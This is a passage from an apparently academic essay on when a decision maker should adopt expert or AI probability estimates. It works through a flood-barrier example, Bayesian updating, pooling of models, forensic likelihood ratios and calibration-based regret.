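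You would also use Alice's probabilities to make decisions. Suppose a fair loses 100 when it rains, and the organiser can prevent this by hiring a marquee for 72. Using the overall 40%, the organiser never hires one and loses 2,400 over the 60 days. Using Alice's probabilities, the organiser hires one on 24 days and has no marquee on six days when it rains, which costs 2,328 in total. Her probabilities do better even though this is close to the worst case for them, since 72 lies in the narrow range where she is overconfident. At any other hiring cost, they would also do at least as well as the 40%.

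An organiser who hears each forecast and knows what it is worth can do better still. When Alice is at 75%, the chance of rain is really 70%, which is too low to justify paying 72. Hiring the marquee only on the four days when she is certain brings the total down to 2,288. So you can prefer an expert's probabilities to your own and still have something to add once you hear them. (This is a matter of updating on her forecast by Bayes' theorem.)

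A discussion under the essay includes a more extreme case. Your credence in rain is 0.5, and Alice's is always 0.6 or 0.4. You are certain it will rain if hers is 0.6 and stay dry if hers is 0.4. You would rather bet with her credences than with your own, but you think she is hugely underconfident, so you defer to her about the rain but not about how good her forecasts are.

(Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, uses "local" differently, for deferring to an expert's probability for each claim taken separately, as opposed to all of her probabilities at once. Gallow proves that these two kinds of deference differ only for experts whose opinions follow a very unusual circular pattern.)

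### Where the trust comes from

Dorst and colleagues showed that someone willing to hand over every decision about a single question must have Total Trust on that question. They conjectured the converse but did not prove it. Our official doesn't need that proof, because the simple argument about the barrier already covers a choice between two options that depends on a single yes-or-no question.

*Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson, 2026) shows that the equivalence can also fail when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose that someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, an expert learns only that it took at least n. She can choose from an endless series of bets, each of which pays only if the number of flips exceeds a certain threshold, with larger prizes for higher thresholds. Her probabilities allow her to choose the bet that requires more than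 n flips, and she always loses. You can totally trust her and still do better by choosing one of the bets in advance. Weatherson concedes that models with unlimited payoffs are known to give strange results, and a town's flood losses are limited.

A much bigger gap for our purposes is that the theorems don't explain how anyone could come to trust an expert. They specify how a person's opinions about the expert must fit together, but not whether she has good reason for them. A man convinced that his horoscope tracked floods could satisfy Total Trust, and would prefer to follow it in deciding about the barrier.

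According to the second premise of the argument against acting on others' estimates, the official must know what 0.3 means. Under Total Trust, she needn't know whether the figure is someone's credence or a share of simulator runs, as long as she has good reason to let her own credence cross her threshold when the figure does. The first premise still holds in a sense, because she relies on her own credences when she judges that the forecaster's will serve her better. She needs some basis for that judgement, such as an understanding of the model or evidence that its past forecasts were calibrated.

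### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Suppose she has such a basis. Philosophers disagree about what should happen, once the forecast arrives, to her own reasons for expecting a flood or a dry night. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should replace those reasons, which is called the preemption view. Others, including Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger, think she should weigh the verdict together with everything else she knows, which is called the total evidence view.

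The main argument for replacement, which goes back to the philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose that, over 100 nights, the forecaster is right about whether the town will flood on 90 and the official is right on 70, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34 nights, and the forecaster is right on 27 of those. If the official follows her own judgment in some of the disagreements, with no reliable way to tell which ones she has right, she will usually do worse than if she always followed the forecaster.

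Partly deferring to an expert's probabilities can be as bad as ignoring them. If the fair's organiser averaged the overall 40% with Alice's figure, the result would never be above 70%, so the organiser would never hire the marquee and would lose 2,400, the same as without Alice. Replacing the 40% with Alice's figure would reduce the loss to 2,328, and knowing that her 75% should be read as 70% would reduce it to 2,288. The argument therefore counts only against adding to an expert's verdict without knowing how the expert goes wrong.

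Lackey objects that someone who has set aside all her own reasons couldn't recognise an outrageous verdict. Suppose the bulletin predicted that the water would rise 40 metres above the quay. Zagzebski can reply that the official should be more confident that the prediction is false than that the forecaster is reliable tonight, so she should stop treating him as an authority. This reply is sensible, but it means the official keeps at least enough of her own judgement to notice when something has gone badly wrong.

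### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems may qualify as authorities because they are more reliable than their users, whether or not they have beliefs. He argues that the standard objections to replacement become more serious with AI, even though replacement is especially tempting there because a narrow system doesn't get tired and may be more consistent than a human expert.

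One is that authorities can overlook things their users know. People who see an AI system succeed again and again may assume that it has already considered whatever they have noticed. Another is that it can be hard to escape a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, but an AI system may give no such warning, and it may also influence what other information its users see. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to examine. (This last objection fits an image classifier better than a language model, which can at least write an explanation. But the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments trusted longer explanations more without becoming any better at spotting errors.)

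Lange therefore recommends treating an AI system's output as one strong reason among others. By default, the user defers to a system that has shown itself to be reliable, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference on any of four grounds. In the flood case, they would look like this:

- The question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system. For example, the developers tested it only on sandy coasts, and the quay is on an estuary.
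- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors, such as a run of missed floods whenever the wind blows from the north.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, as when the forecasting centre gives 0.05 and the AI system gives 0.3.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as last week's dredging of the channel.

Lange claims several benefits for this approach. A user who has to watch for these problems must keep her own skills, which should slow the loss of expertise that comes from leaving everything to a machine. The approach also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because someone has to notice when the system's authority has lapsed. And it explains why distrust of an unproven system can be reasonable. Lange thinks few of today's systems easily meet his standard, though some medical imaging systems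 come close. The benefit to skills is the least certain, since telling people to stay alert doesn't ensure that they will, and he offers no experimental evidence for it.

A defender of replacement could accept most of this. The first three grounds are reasons to doubt that the system is an authority on the question, and Zagzebski's rule applies only to authorities. When none of the four grounds applies, Lange's user defers, so her own reasons count for little more than they would under replacement. The remaining disagreement is about the fourth ground, where the system is still more reliable overall but the user has information that the system lacks.

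Even then, adding her evidence herself is risky. Suppose she sees that the river is high and thinks this doubles the odds of a flood. If the system's 0.3 already reflects the river's height, she will count it twice and arrive at about 0.46. A hospital with a threshold of 0.4 would then pay for protection it didn't need. She may also misjudge evidence that really is new. Dredging might protect the quay by carrying away river water, or endanger it by letting in more of the tide, and the forecasters are better placed to know which. The philosopher Adam Elga's rule for such cases is to adopt the probability the expert would have if given your evidence. If there is time, the official can tell the forecasters about the dredging and defer to their revised figure. Otherwise, Lange seems right that she shouldn't ignore what she knows, but she should be cautious about how much she adjusts the system's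 probability.

### When two experts disagree

Lange's third ground covers when the official should reconsider, but not what she should believe instead. Suppose two forecasting centres serve the town, and she would adopt either one's probability if she heard it alone. As Weatherson explains, Dmitri Gallow proved in 2018 that she can't consistently plan to take a fixed weighted average when they disagree, though settling somewhere in between seems natural. Snow Zhang has since extended the result to any rule that yields a figure between the two, provided each centre could give only finitely many different figures.

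To see why, suppose 0.6 is the highest probability either centre ever gives. The official adopts 0.6 if both centres give it, but a lower probability if the first gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.3. Her probability therefore averages less than 0.6 over the nights when the first centre gives 0.6, unless the second always gives 0.6 on those nights too. But she was supposed to adopt the first centre's 0.6 on hearing it alone, which requires that average to be 0.6. So the centres can never disagree when one of them gives 0.6. The same reasoning applies to the next highest figure, and so on down, until they can never disagree at all.

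One solution is to give more weight to agreement between models. Floods occurred 60% of the time when the surge and river models both gave a probability of 0.30, but 10% of the time when one gave 0.30 and the other 0.03. An official who knew this could adopt either model's probability when she had only one, and assign a probability well above 0.30 when both gave 0.30.

Another option is to treat one expert as better informed and always follow her. Weatherson also constructs a case in which the user doesn't know which of two experts is better informed. A coin toss decided which one would have all of the other's information and more, and both could give any of infinitely many probabilities. Extreme probabilities suggest more information, so the user leans towards whichever expert is further from 0.5. If one gives 0.75 and the other 0.6, the user's own probability ends up closer to 0.75.

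Giving more weight to the expert with the more extreme probability is sound only if both experts handle their information well, since an overconfident forecaster also gives extreme figures. An official who receives a flood probability of 0.3 from one forecasting centre and 0.6 from another can't tell from the numbers which centre knows more, or how much of their evidence is the same. If both rely on the same tide gauge, any later agreement between them would mean much less than if they had measured the water separately.

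## Treating the estimate as evidence

An official who doesn't want to defer to the model can still treat the fact that it gave 0.3 tonight as an observation, like a reading on a tide gauge, and revise her own credence in a flood. She then acts on her own probability, as the argument's first premise requires.

In papers published between 1971 and 1977, Peter Morris showed that a decision maker should respond to an expert's opinion by asking how likely the expert was to give it if the event is going to happen, and how likely if it isn't. In 1979 Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown considered an outside observer who treats someone's stated probabilities as data, even if they are inconsistent. This observer could learn from a forecaster who gave 0.3 to a flood and 0.8 to a dry night, though nobody could consistently adopt both figures.

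Simon French wrote about updating on another person's opinion in 1980. In *Expert judgment*, he calls our official's situation the expert problem, in which one decision maker consults experts about a defined decision. He distinguishes it from the group decision problem, where several people must decide together, and the textbook problem, where experts address issues before anyone has defined the decisions. Bayes' theorem fits the expert problem best, because it is clear whose credence should change.

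### The official's calculation

She needs two figures about the model. Over a year it gives many different probabilities, and in this example it gives exactly 0.3 before 24% of floods and on 8% of the tides that leave the quay dry. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, so here it is 0.24 / 0.08, or 3. Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

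odds after the forecast = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The official starts from the town's base rate of 0.1. Her deputy starts from 0.05, because he thinks last week's dredging has halved the risk.

| | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 0.25 | Raise the barrier, paying 20 to avert an expected loss of 25 |
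| Deputy | 0.05 | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | About 0.14 | Leave it down, because the expected loss is only 14 |

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 tides, the official expects 100 to bring floods and 900 not to. The official also expects a forecast of 0.3 before 24 of the tides that flood and 72 of those that don't. So 24 of the 96 tides with that forecast bring floods, which is 25%.

Both can be rational. They agree about the model and apply the same rule, but start from different credences. Anyone who starts above about 0.077 will end up above the threshold of 0.2. One may have better reasons than the other for their starting credence, though, and if they have time, they would do better to argue about the dredging than about the forecast.

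The calculation doesn't use the number 0.3. If the model had displayed an amber light on the same nights, the official would still have reached 0.25. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) gives an example from firearms testing in which the literal meaning of an expert's words is misleading. Examiners compared pairs of spent cartridge cases and could answer "inconclusive". They gave that answer for 1% of the pairs fired by the same gun and about 34% of the pairs fired by different guns, so "inconclusive" is fairly strong evidence that the guns were different, with a likelihood ratio of about 33.

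As with Total Trust, the official does not need to know what kind of probability 0.3 is, provided she knows how often the forecaster gives that figure before floods and before dry nights. Adopting the forecaster's figure becomes a special case. If the likelihood ratio were about 3.9 instead of 3, she would move from 0.1 to 0.3.

### What she has to know about the model

Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, doubts that real people can follow this method. In his example, you open a weather app and see a 30% chance that a hurricane will strike London on Thursday. To apply Bayes' theorem, you need to have already had one credence that the hurricane would strike and another that the app would give that exact figure, but you had never considered either possibility. You would need similar credences for every figure that any expert might give on any subject. Roussos also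 asks why your uninformed prior should matter once a reliable forecaster has given a figure. He also objects that the method gives the figure no special role, although your credence should normally end up close to it.

The last two objections seem weaker in the flood case. Our official knows how often her quay floods, and it would be strange to ignore that. Whether her credence should be close to 0.3 depends on how the model behaves, which she has to consider when using the method. The number of judgements the method requires is a more serious problem.

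Lund and Iyer imagine someone who can't make those judgements. Alice is a layperson who reasons perfectly by Bayes' theorem, and Bert is an examiner who tells her that a fingerprint from a burglary matches a suspect's. Alice assumes that Bert has some skill but doesn't know how much. Averaging over his possible skill levels, she puts the probability that he would report a match at 8/15 if the print is the suspect's and 2/15 if it isn't, so her likelihood ratio is only 4.

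Bert then shows her a study of examiners who compared prints from known sources. They reported a match in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. Alice's ratio rises to 358. The raw rates would give about 418, but six false matches are too few to estimate the rate precisely. In another version, Bert announces a likelihood ratio of a billion but shows her no data, and her own ratio is only about 2. The exact figure depends on how Lund and Iyer represent her ignorance, but a stranger's confidence does seem to be weak evidence if you have no idea how often such strangers are confident and wrong.

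The official also needs a source for her 24% and 8%. Suppose she has records of 100 forecasts, and the model gave 0.3 before two of the ten floods and seven of the 90 dry nights. Two of those nine nights brought floods, so she puts the chance of a flood at about 0.22 and raises the barrier. If the model had given 0.3 before only one of the floods, she would put it at about 0.13 and leave the barrier down, so her decision depends on the model's forecast before a single flood.

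French adds that the records have to cover the whole process that produced the estimate. A consultant might ask the forecaster for the chance of a high surge and the chance that the sluice fails, then combine the answers. The result depends on how the consultant split the question as well as on what the forecaster knows, so the official would need records of how well the two predict floods together, not just the forecaster's own record. French also complains that analysts usually forget modelling error and seldom treat the choice of model as a source of uncertainty.

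She must also know what the model has already taken into account, or she may count the same evidence twice. In an extreme case, the model gives 0.3 on every night with a northerly gale and on no other night. Of the 96 nights with gales, 24 bring floods. An official who has seen the gale is already 25% confident that there will be a flood, and the forecast adds nothing. If she still multiplies her odds of 1 to 3 by 3, she gets even odds, or 0.5. The ratio of 3 is right for someone who knows only the base rate, but once she knows about the gale, she needs the ratio for nights with gales, which is 1.

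A second model creates a similar problem. Suppose it also gives 0.3 tonight and has a likelihood ratio of 3 when used alone. If the models' errors are independent, the official can multiply her odds by 3 twice and reach a probability of 0.5. If the second model is a copy of the first under another name, she should stay at 0.25. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If both models give 0.3 before 18% of floods and on 4% of dry nights, the combined ratio is 4.5 and she reaches about 0.33. But she can't work out the combined ratio from each model's separate record.

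### Pooling

Thirteen models that each give either a high or a low figure can produce 8,192 combinations, and no town has had enough floods to estimate a likelihood ratio for each. So people often combine the models' probabilities with a formula, which statisticians call pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to probabilities near 0 or 1.

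The choice between linear and geometric pooling can affect what the official does. If one model gives 0.05 and another 0.4, and she weights them equally, linear pooling gives 0.225 and she raises the barrier. Geometric pooling gives about 0.16 and she leaves it down. Both formulas always give a figure within the range of the models' estimates, so if both models give 0.3, the pooled figure is 0.3. But if each model started from the base rate of 0.1 and reached 0.3 using entirely separate evidence, Bayes' theorem would give about 0.62. Pooling lets her avoid judging how the models' evidence overlaps, but it can ignore the extra support that their agreement provides.

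Roussos cautiously recommends linear pooling for experts, partly because the average does at least as well, on common measures such as squared error, as a model picked at random can be expected to do. With figures of 0.05 and 0.4, a random pick has an expected squared error of about 0.63 if the town floods and 0.08 if it doesn't, while the average has errors of about 0.60 and 0.05. So someone who can't tell which model is better has a reason to prefer the average to a random choice. But this isn't a reason to ignore everything except the average, which Roussos thinks causes trouble in hurricane insurance.

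Insurers need to know the chance that a hurricane will reach land, and many buy estimates from specialist firms. One leading firm, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), offered a five-year forecast that averaged 13 models. The models differed in how they got from sea temperatures to hurricanes on land and in whether they included the Indian and Pacific oceans. They were also based on different explanations for why there were few hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s. Some assumed that those decades were a cool phase that could return as part of a natural cycle. Others assumed that the cooling came from particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, and therefore predicted more hurricanes in future.

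RMS began in 2006 by asking a panel of experts for the rate. Later it had experts choose weights for a set of models, and after 2011 it weighted each model by how well it reproduced past hurricane numbers. The firm hoped that this would be more objective, but Roussos doubts that the scores should be relied on so heavily. By mid-2018 the standard database contained only about 300 storms for the whole US Atlantic coast, about 120 of them in Florida. Climate change may also mean that the models that best reproduce the past aren't the best at predicting the future. Insurers also measure a model's skill in different ways, which can favour different models. Roussos argues that choosing a measure involves value judgements that are hidden from the people who use the average.

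An average also hides how much the models' estimates differ. A buyer who receives a probability of 0.007 can't tell whether the estimates were all close to that or ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. Each model is weighted only relative to the others, so the best of several bad models still gets the largest weight.

Roussos's last objection is that the average may be a figure that every expert rejects. Suppose scientists agree that the chance of a hurricane is either low or high, depending on which of two theories is true. Averaging gives a moderate chance, which no credible theory supports. I find this less worrying for a single decision. If the chance of a flood is 0.05 when the sluice works and 0.45 when it is broken, and the official thinks these equally likely, her expected loss with the barrier down is 25. She should raise it, even though 0.25 isn't the right chance in either case. An insurer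 with thousands of policies has more reason to worry. If the theory that predicts more hurricanes is true, all the insurer's policies are underpriced at once, and the average doesn't show that risk.

Roussos prefers Brian Hill's approach, in which higher stakes call for a wider range of probabilities, and compares prices in a simplified example. An insurer sells 20 contracts that each pay £100,000 if a hurricane strikes. Holding £100,000 in reserve to back all of them costs the insurer £250 per contract.

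| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of ten models | 0.0072 | £970 |
| Average doubled for safety | 0.0144 | £1,690 |
| Top of a medium-confidence range | 0.0076 | £1,010 |

The doubling represents a practice some insurers described to Roussos and his collaborators: they adjusted prices by judgement because they didn't trust the average. Hill's approach is more systematic and, in this example, much cheaper for customers. However, Roussos builds his range around the best-scoring model, so it still depends somewhat on the scoring method. The range also comes entirely from the ten models, so it doesn't protect against an error they all share.

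### Whose likelihood ratio?

Courts face the expert problem whenever a forensic scientist testifies. Many report a likelihood ratio, such as how many times more probable their findings are if the DNA at a crime scene is the defendant's than if it is someone else's. Jurors can then multiply that ratio by their own prior odds, based on the other evidence. This seems to avoid the problem of adopting an expert's conclusion, because the expert reports only how strong the evidence is.

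*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) argues that Bayesian decision theory doesn't support this procedure. The theory describes how one person should combine her own prior odds with her own likelihood ratio. It doesn't justify replacing her ratio with an expert's, which may differ from hers for good reasons.

One reason is that the ratio depends on who else might have left the DNA. Suppose a partial DNA profile matches the defendant, and would match one stranger in 1,000. If the only alternative is a stranger, the ratio is 1,000. But a juror may think that, if the defendant is innocent, there is a 1% chance that the DNA is his brother's. If a brother has a one in four chance of matching, her ratio is only about 290. The expert can't calculate her ratio without knowing how likely she thinks it is that the DNA is the brother's.

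People can also choose different statistical models. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) describes a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Three people can apply Bayes' theorem correctly to these tosses and still disagree about the probability of heads on the ninth. Someone who was certain the machine was fair answers 0.5. Someone who initially thought every degree of bias equally likely answers 0.6. A third person, who allows for each toss to depend on the one before, answers 0.325, because the last toss was tails.

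Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the original argument a straw man. They agree that jurors must form their own ratios and say that nobody had recommended otherwise. In their account, experts explain their methods and assumptions, lawyers cross-examine them, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the expert's figure. They add that experts should discuss the alternatives, such as the brother, with both sides beforehand. They worry that the criticism will drive courts back to cruder testimony, and note that someone used it in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

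Lund and Iyer answered with quotations. Bernard Robertson, who later co-wrote the response, had written with a colleague in 1992 that an expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Colin Aitken and Anders Nordgaard, also forensic statisticians, openly defended handing over the ratio. They argued that under certain conditions a juror who uses the expert's ratio reaches the same conclusion as one person who had both the juror's information and the expert's. Lund and Iyer replied that this works only if the juror also accepts the expert's modelling choices, which aren't facts.

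So the straw man charge isn't entirely fair, though most of the disagreement is about practice. Gittelson and colleagues accept that a juror may use the expert's ratio if she trusts the expert to do better than she would. Lund and Iyer want experts to give her enough data to judge that for herself. They think people who couldn't follow the chemistry could still understand that a method made no mistakes in 100 blind tests, though they don't expect jurors to do Alice's calculations.

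### Two programs and one DNA sample

A drug case in California shows how much the results of two expert systems can differ. The defendant asked for DNA tests on two drug packages, each of which carried a mixture of DNA from two people. Analysts used two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, on one of the mixtures. These programs work out which combinations of people could have produced a mixture and calculate a likelihood ratio, although *When algorithms testify* (2026) points out that an analyst still oversees the important decisions.

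*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that results from both STRmix and TrueAllele supported the claim that the defendant's DNA was not in the mixture. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. A juror who began 99% sure that the DNA was his would still be about 80% sure after using the STRmix figure. If she used 1.2 million instead, she would put the chance at less than one in 10,000. No jury had to choose between these figures, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea deal.

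Thompson traces the gap to subtle differences in the programs' modelling and settings, including the analytical threshold. A DNA test produces a chart of peaks, and laboratories often ignore peaks below a certain height because they may be noise. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in a *Commentary on* Thompson's paper, say that this threshold explains the difference. (Mark Perlin's company makes TrueAllele.) TrueAllele used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. When they ran STRmix again with other thresholds, its ratio changed enormously:

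| Threshold | Peaks used | STRmix ratio against the defendant's DNA being present |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

*Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023) also finds that the programs' results become more similar when their inputs do. This explains the gap well, but a juror still can't tell from it which ratio to use. Someone has to decide which small peaks to include, and that decision changed STRmix's ratio by a factor of millions. The ratio was higher with 38 peaks than with 54, so more data didn't always produce a stronger result.

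Gaps this large seem unusual. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a review, reports that STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, agreed to four significant figures on DNA from one person and generally to within a factor of ten on mixtures. But *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* includes two-person mixtures on which the programs differed more than a thousandfold, and each program gave the higher ratio in some cases.

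A juror who hears two different ratios can't adopt both. Under an approach Lund and Iyer take from Morris, she should form her own ratio by asking how probable this pair of results would be if the defendant's DNA were in the mixture, and how probable if it weren't. To estimate those probabilities, she would need to see how both programs perform on mixtures that contain equally little DNA and come from known people. Thompson likewise calls for tests on samples that closely resemble the evidence.

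## Relying on a track record instead of understanding

The tests that Thompson wants would show a juror how often a DNA program is right, but not how it works. Many people think the success rate is all she needs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because it kept relieving pain. The official could have the same kind of reason to use a flood model if she has watched it forecast well for years. The argument's second premise requires a good reason to adopt the model's figure, and the model's record may be that reason even if nobody can explain a single forecast.

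In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a similar view of computer simulations, which may run through far more steps than anyone could check. They argued that scientists can justifiably believe a simulation's results if the process that produced them is reliable, meaning it mostly gives correct results. They called the view computational reliabilism, after Alvin Goldman's theory that reliable processes are what justify beliefs in general. They describe four sources of evidence for reliability. Scientists can test the code and compare its output with observations, check whether the results survive changes to the model, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and draw on experts' knowledge. The view still requires somebody to understand enough to choose the right tests, though that person needn't be the official.

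A well-known objection to reliabilism comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a clairvoyant called Norman. Norman can reliably sense where the American president is, but has no evidence of this power. One day he becomes convinced that the president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought the belief irrational, because from Norman's point of view it is only a hunch. An official who trusted a reliable model without looking at its record would be in Norman's position. The objection is much weaker against an official who has checked the record, but she then needs to know what a record must show and whether it applies to tonight.

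### What calibration guarantees

Suppose that the official knows the model's figure each night and nothing else that bears on floods. If the model is calibrated, a fraction *p* of the nights on which it gives the figure *p* bring floods. Her average loss over those nights from making the same decision *d* every time is therefore

*p* × (loss from *d* if it floods) + (1 − *p*) × (loss from *d* if it stays dry).

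She would calculate the same expected loss if she believed the figure, so believing it leads her to the decision that is best, on average, for nights with that figure. This holds for every figure the model gives, so no rule for turning its figures into decisions can beat treating them as true. Her regret, which is how much less she would have lost by using the best such rule, is zero.

This doesn't depend on her costs, so one bulletin can serve the official, the orchard grower and the hospital. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibrated forecasts leave every user whose losses are bounded without regret in the long run, and that only calibrated forecasts do. They also prove that a user's regret equals the forecasts' calibration error, measured in her own losses. If only 15% of the nights forecast at 0.3 brought floods, the official's regret would be 20 − 15 = 5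 per night on those nights. If every forecast is within 0.05 of the true frequency, following the model costs her at most 5 a night more than the best rule.

Miscalibration harms only some users. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster says 0.4 on half of all days and 0.6 on the rest, but the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. Someone who can pay 30 to prevent a loss of 100 would pay every day, wasting an average of 10 on each of the 0.4 days. Someone whose protection costs 50 would lose nothing, because each forecast falls on the same side of his threshold as the true frequency. Hu and Wu measure a forecaster's error by the most any user could lose by trusting it.

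The link between calibration and regret has roots in game theory. Foster and Vohra (1997) proved in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that if two players play the same game repeatedly, and each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and chooses the best reply, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither player could gain by replacing one of her moves with another every time she used it.

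Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can get as close as she likes to calibration on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about rivers or weather. A calibrated record therefore doesn't show that the forecaster has any insight, or even that her forecasts are useful. For instance, the model that repeats our town's base rate of 0.1 every night is calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) describe two perfectly calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other says 50% every day.

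The two forecasters can be distinguished by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. The score is the sum of the calibration error and refinement, which measures how well the forecasts sort rainy days from dry ones. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25. In our town, the model that always gives 0.1 scores 0.09, and the one that gives 0.3 on some nights and 0.03 on others scores about 0.077. This small difference was worth 100 to the town over forty tides. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by their Brier scores, since anyone can make the calibration error tiny.

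A good Brier score isn't enough either. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme et al., 2023) shows that optimising a single score of this kind doesn't guarantee low regret for every user, but calibration does. The paper also finds that some miscalibrated forecasts give every user low regret, but it uses a weaker standard, which compares the user only with someone who makes the same decision every time. The official should therefore ask for both calibration and a Brier score better than the base rate's.

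Calibration is much harder to check when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a council wants probabilities for ten bands of water level, each rounded to the nearest tenth. More than 90,000 forecasts are possible, and no record is long enough to test each one. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement, decision calibration, which asks only that forecasts be right in the ways that affect a stated set of decisions. If the council is choosing between three heights of wall, the modeller can group the forecasts that lead to the same choice and make sure the average probabilities in each group are correct.

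This gives the council two assurances. Using the forecasts as if it had the costs of another user in the set wouldn't reduce its average loss, and the average loss it calculates in advance will match its true average loss. The second assurance matters most to users who seldom learn the outcome, such as a hospital that loses touch with its patients. When Zhao and colleagues recalibrated neural networks in this way, decisions based on images of skin lesions improved. They warn that the assurances hold on average, not for each decision, and don't cover users who also consult other information about the case.

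### A user who knows more than the forecast

Our official may well have other information. Suppose the soil is wet on half of the nights when the model gives 0.3 and dry on the rest. Floods follow on 50% of the wet nights and 10% of the dry ones, which makes 30% overall, so the model is calibrated. If she follows the model alone, she raises the barrier every time and pays 20 a night. If she also checks the soil, she pays 20 on wet nights and leaves the barrier down on dry ones, with an expected loss of 10, so her average cost falls to 15 a night.

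No rule that uses the model's figure alone would do better than 20, so her regret was 0 by the earlier standard. Foster and Hart's result covers this case too. A user's regret can only stay the same or grow when she is compared with someone who has finer information, and here it grows from 0 to 5. She couldn't learn from the model's record alone that the soil matters. She would have to learn that the model doesn't account for it, or keep separate records for wet and dry nights.

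People usually combine an AI system's confidence with their own informally. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) considers a user who follows a natural rule. If she would act at given levels of the system's confidence and her own, she would also act if either were higher. The paper proves that in infinitely many situations, every policy that obeys this rule does worse than the best possible policy, even though the system is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence is a good guide.

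To see how, suppose that in the soil example the model gives a 0.15 chance of a flood when it expects a sudden summer storm and 0.3 when it expects long winter rain. The official is more confident of a flood when the soil is wet. That is right in winter, but in summer floods are more likely when the ground is hard and dry, because water runs off it.

| Model's figure | Soil | Tides | Floods | Cheaper decision |
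|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Wet | 100 | 5 | Leave the barrier down |
| 0.15 | Dry | 100 | 25 | Raise it |
| 0.3 | Wet | 100 | 50 | Raise it |
| 0.3 | Dry | 100 | 10 | Leave it down |

The model is calibrated, because floods occur on 30 of the 200 tides where it gives 0.15 and on 60 of the 200 where it gives 0.3. The official's confidence is also informative, since floods occur on 55 of the 200 wet tides but only 35 of the 200 dry ones. But to choose the cheaper decision every time, she must raise the barrier on dry nights when the model gives 0.15 and leave it down on dry nights when it gives 0.3. This policy costs an average of 13.75 a night. The best policy that obeys the natural rule is to raise the barrier only on wet nights when the model gives 0.3, which costs an average of 15.

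Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a user who obeys the rule rational. That seems too generous, since an official who had this table should use it. They argue more persuasively that she is unlikely to discover such an odd policy herself. They recommend aligning the system's confidence with the user's, so that the event never becomes less frequent as either person's or system's confidence rises. One way is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the user's confidence. Here, the system would record the official's opinion first and then display 0.05, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.1, and her threshold of 0.2 would give the right decision every time.

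Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of this in an existing dataset, in which people classified paintings, city photographs, possibly sarcastic comments and census records before and after seeing an AI's confidence. With the AI's help, people did better than they did alone on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers advise caution.

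*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes their follow-up experiment on 703 people. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red, and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated. For one group, the researchers showed too few red cards whenever the pile held more reds than the AI's confidence implied, and too many whenever it held fewer. At any given level of AI confidence, these participants therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely.

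Among people whose first guess was the worse bet, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often. However, the groups had also seen differently biased cards, so alignment may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner comparison kept the misleading cards and recalibrated the AI's confidence, using data from 302 other participants. This improved people's final choices by only about 2 percentage points. The recalibration removed less than half of the worst misalignment, so a more thorough one might do better.

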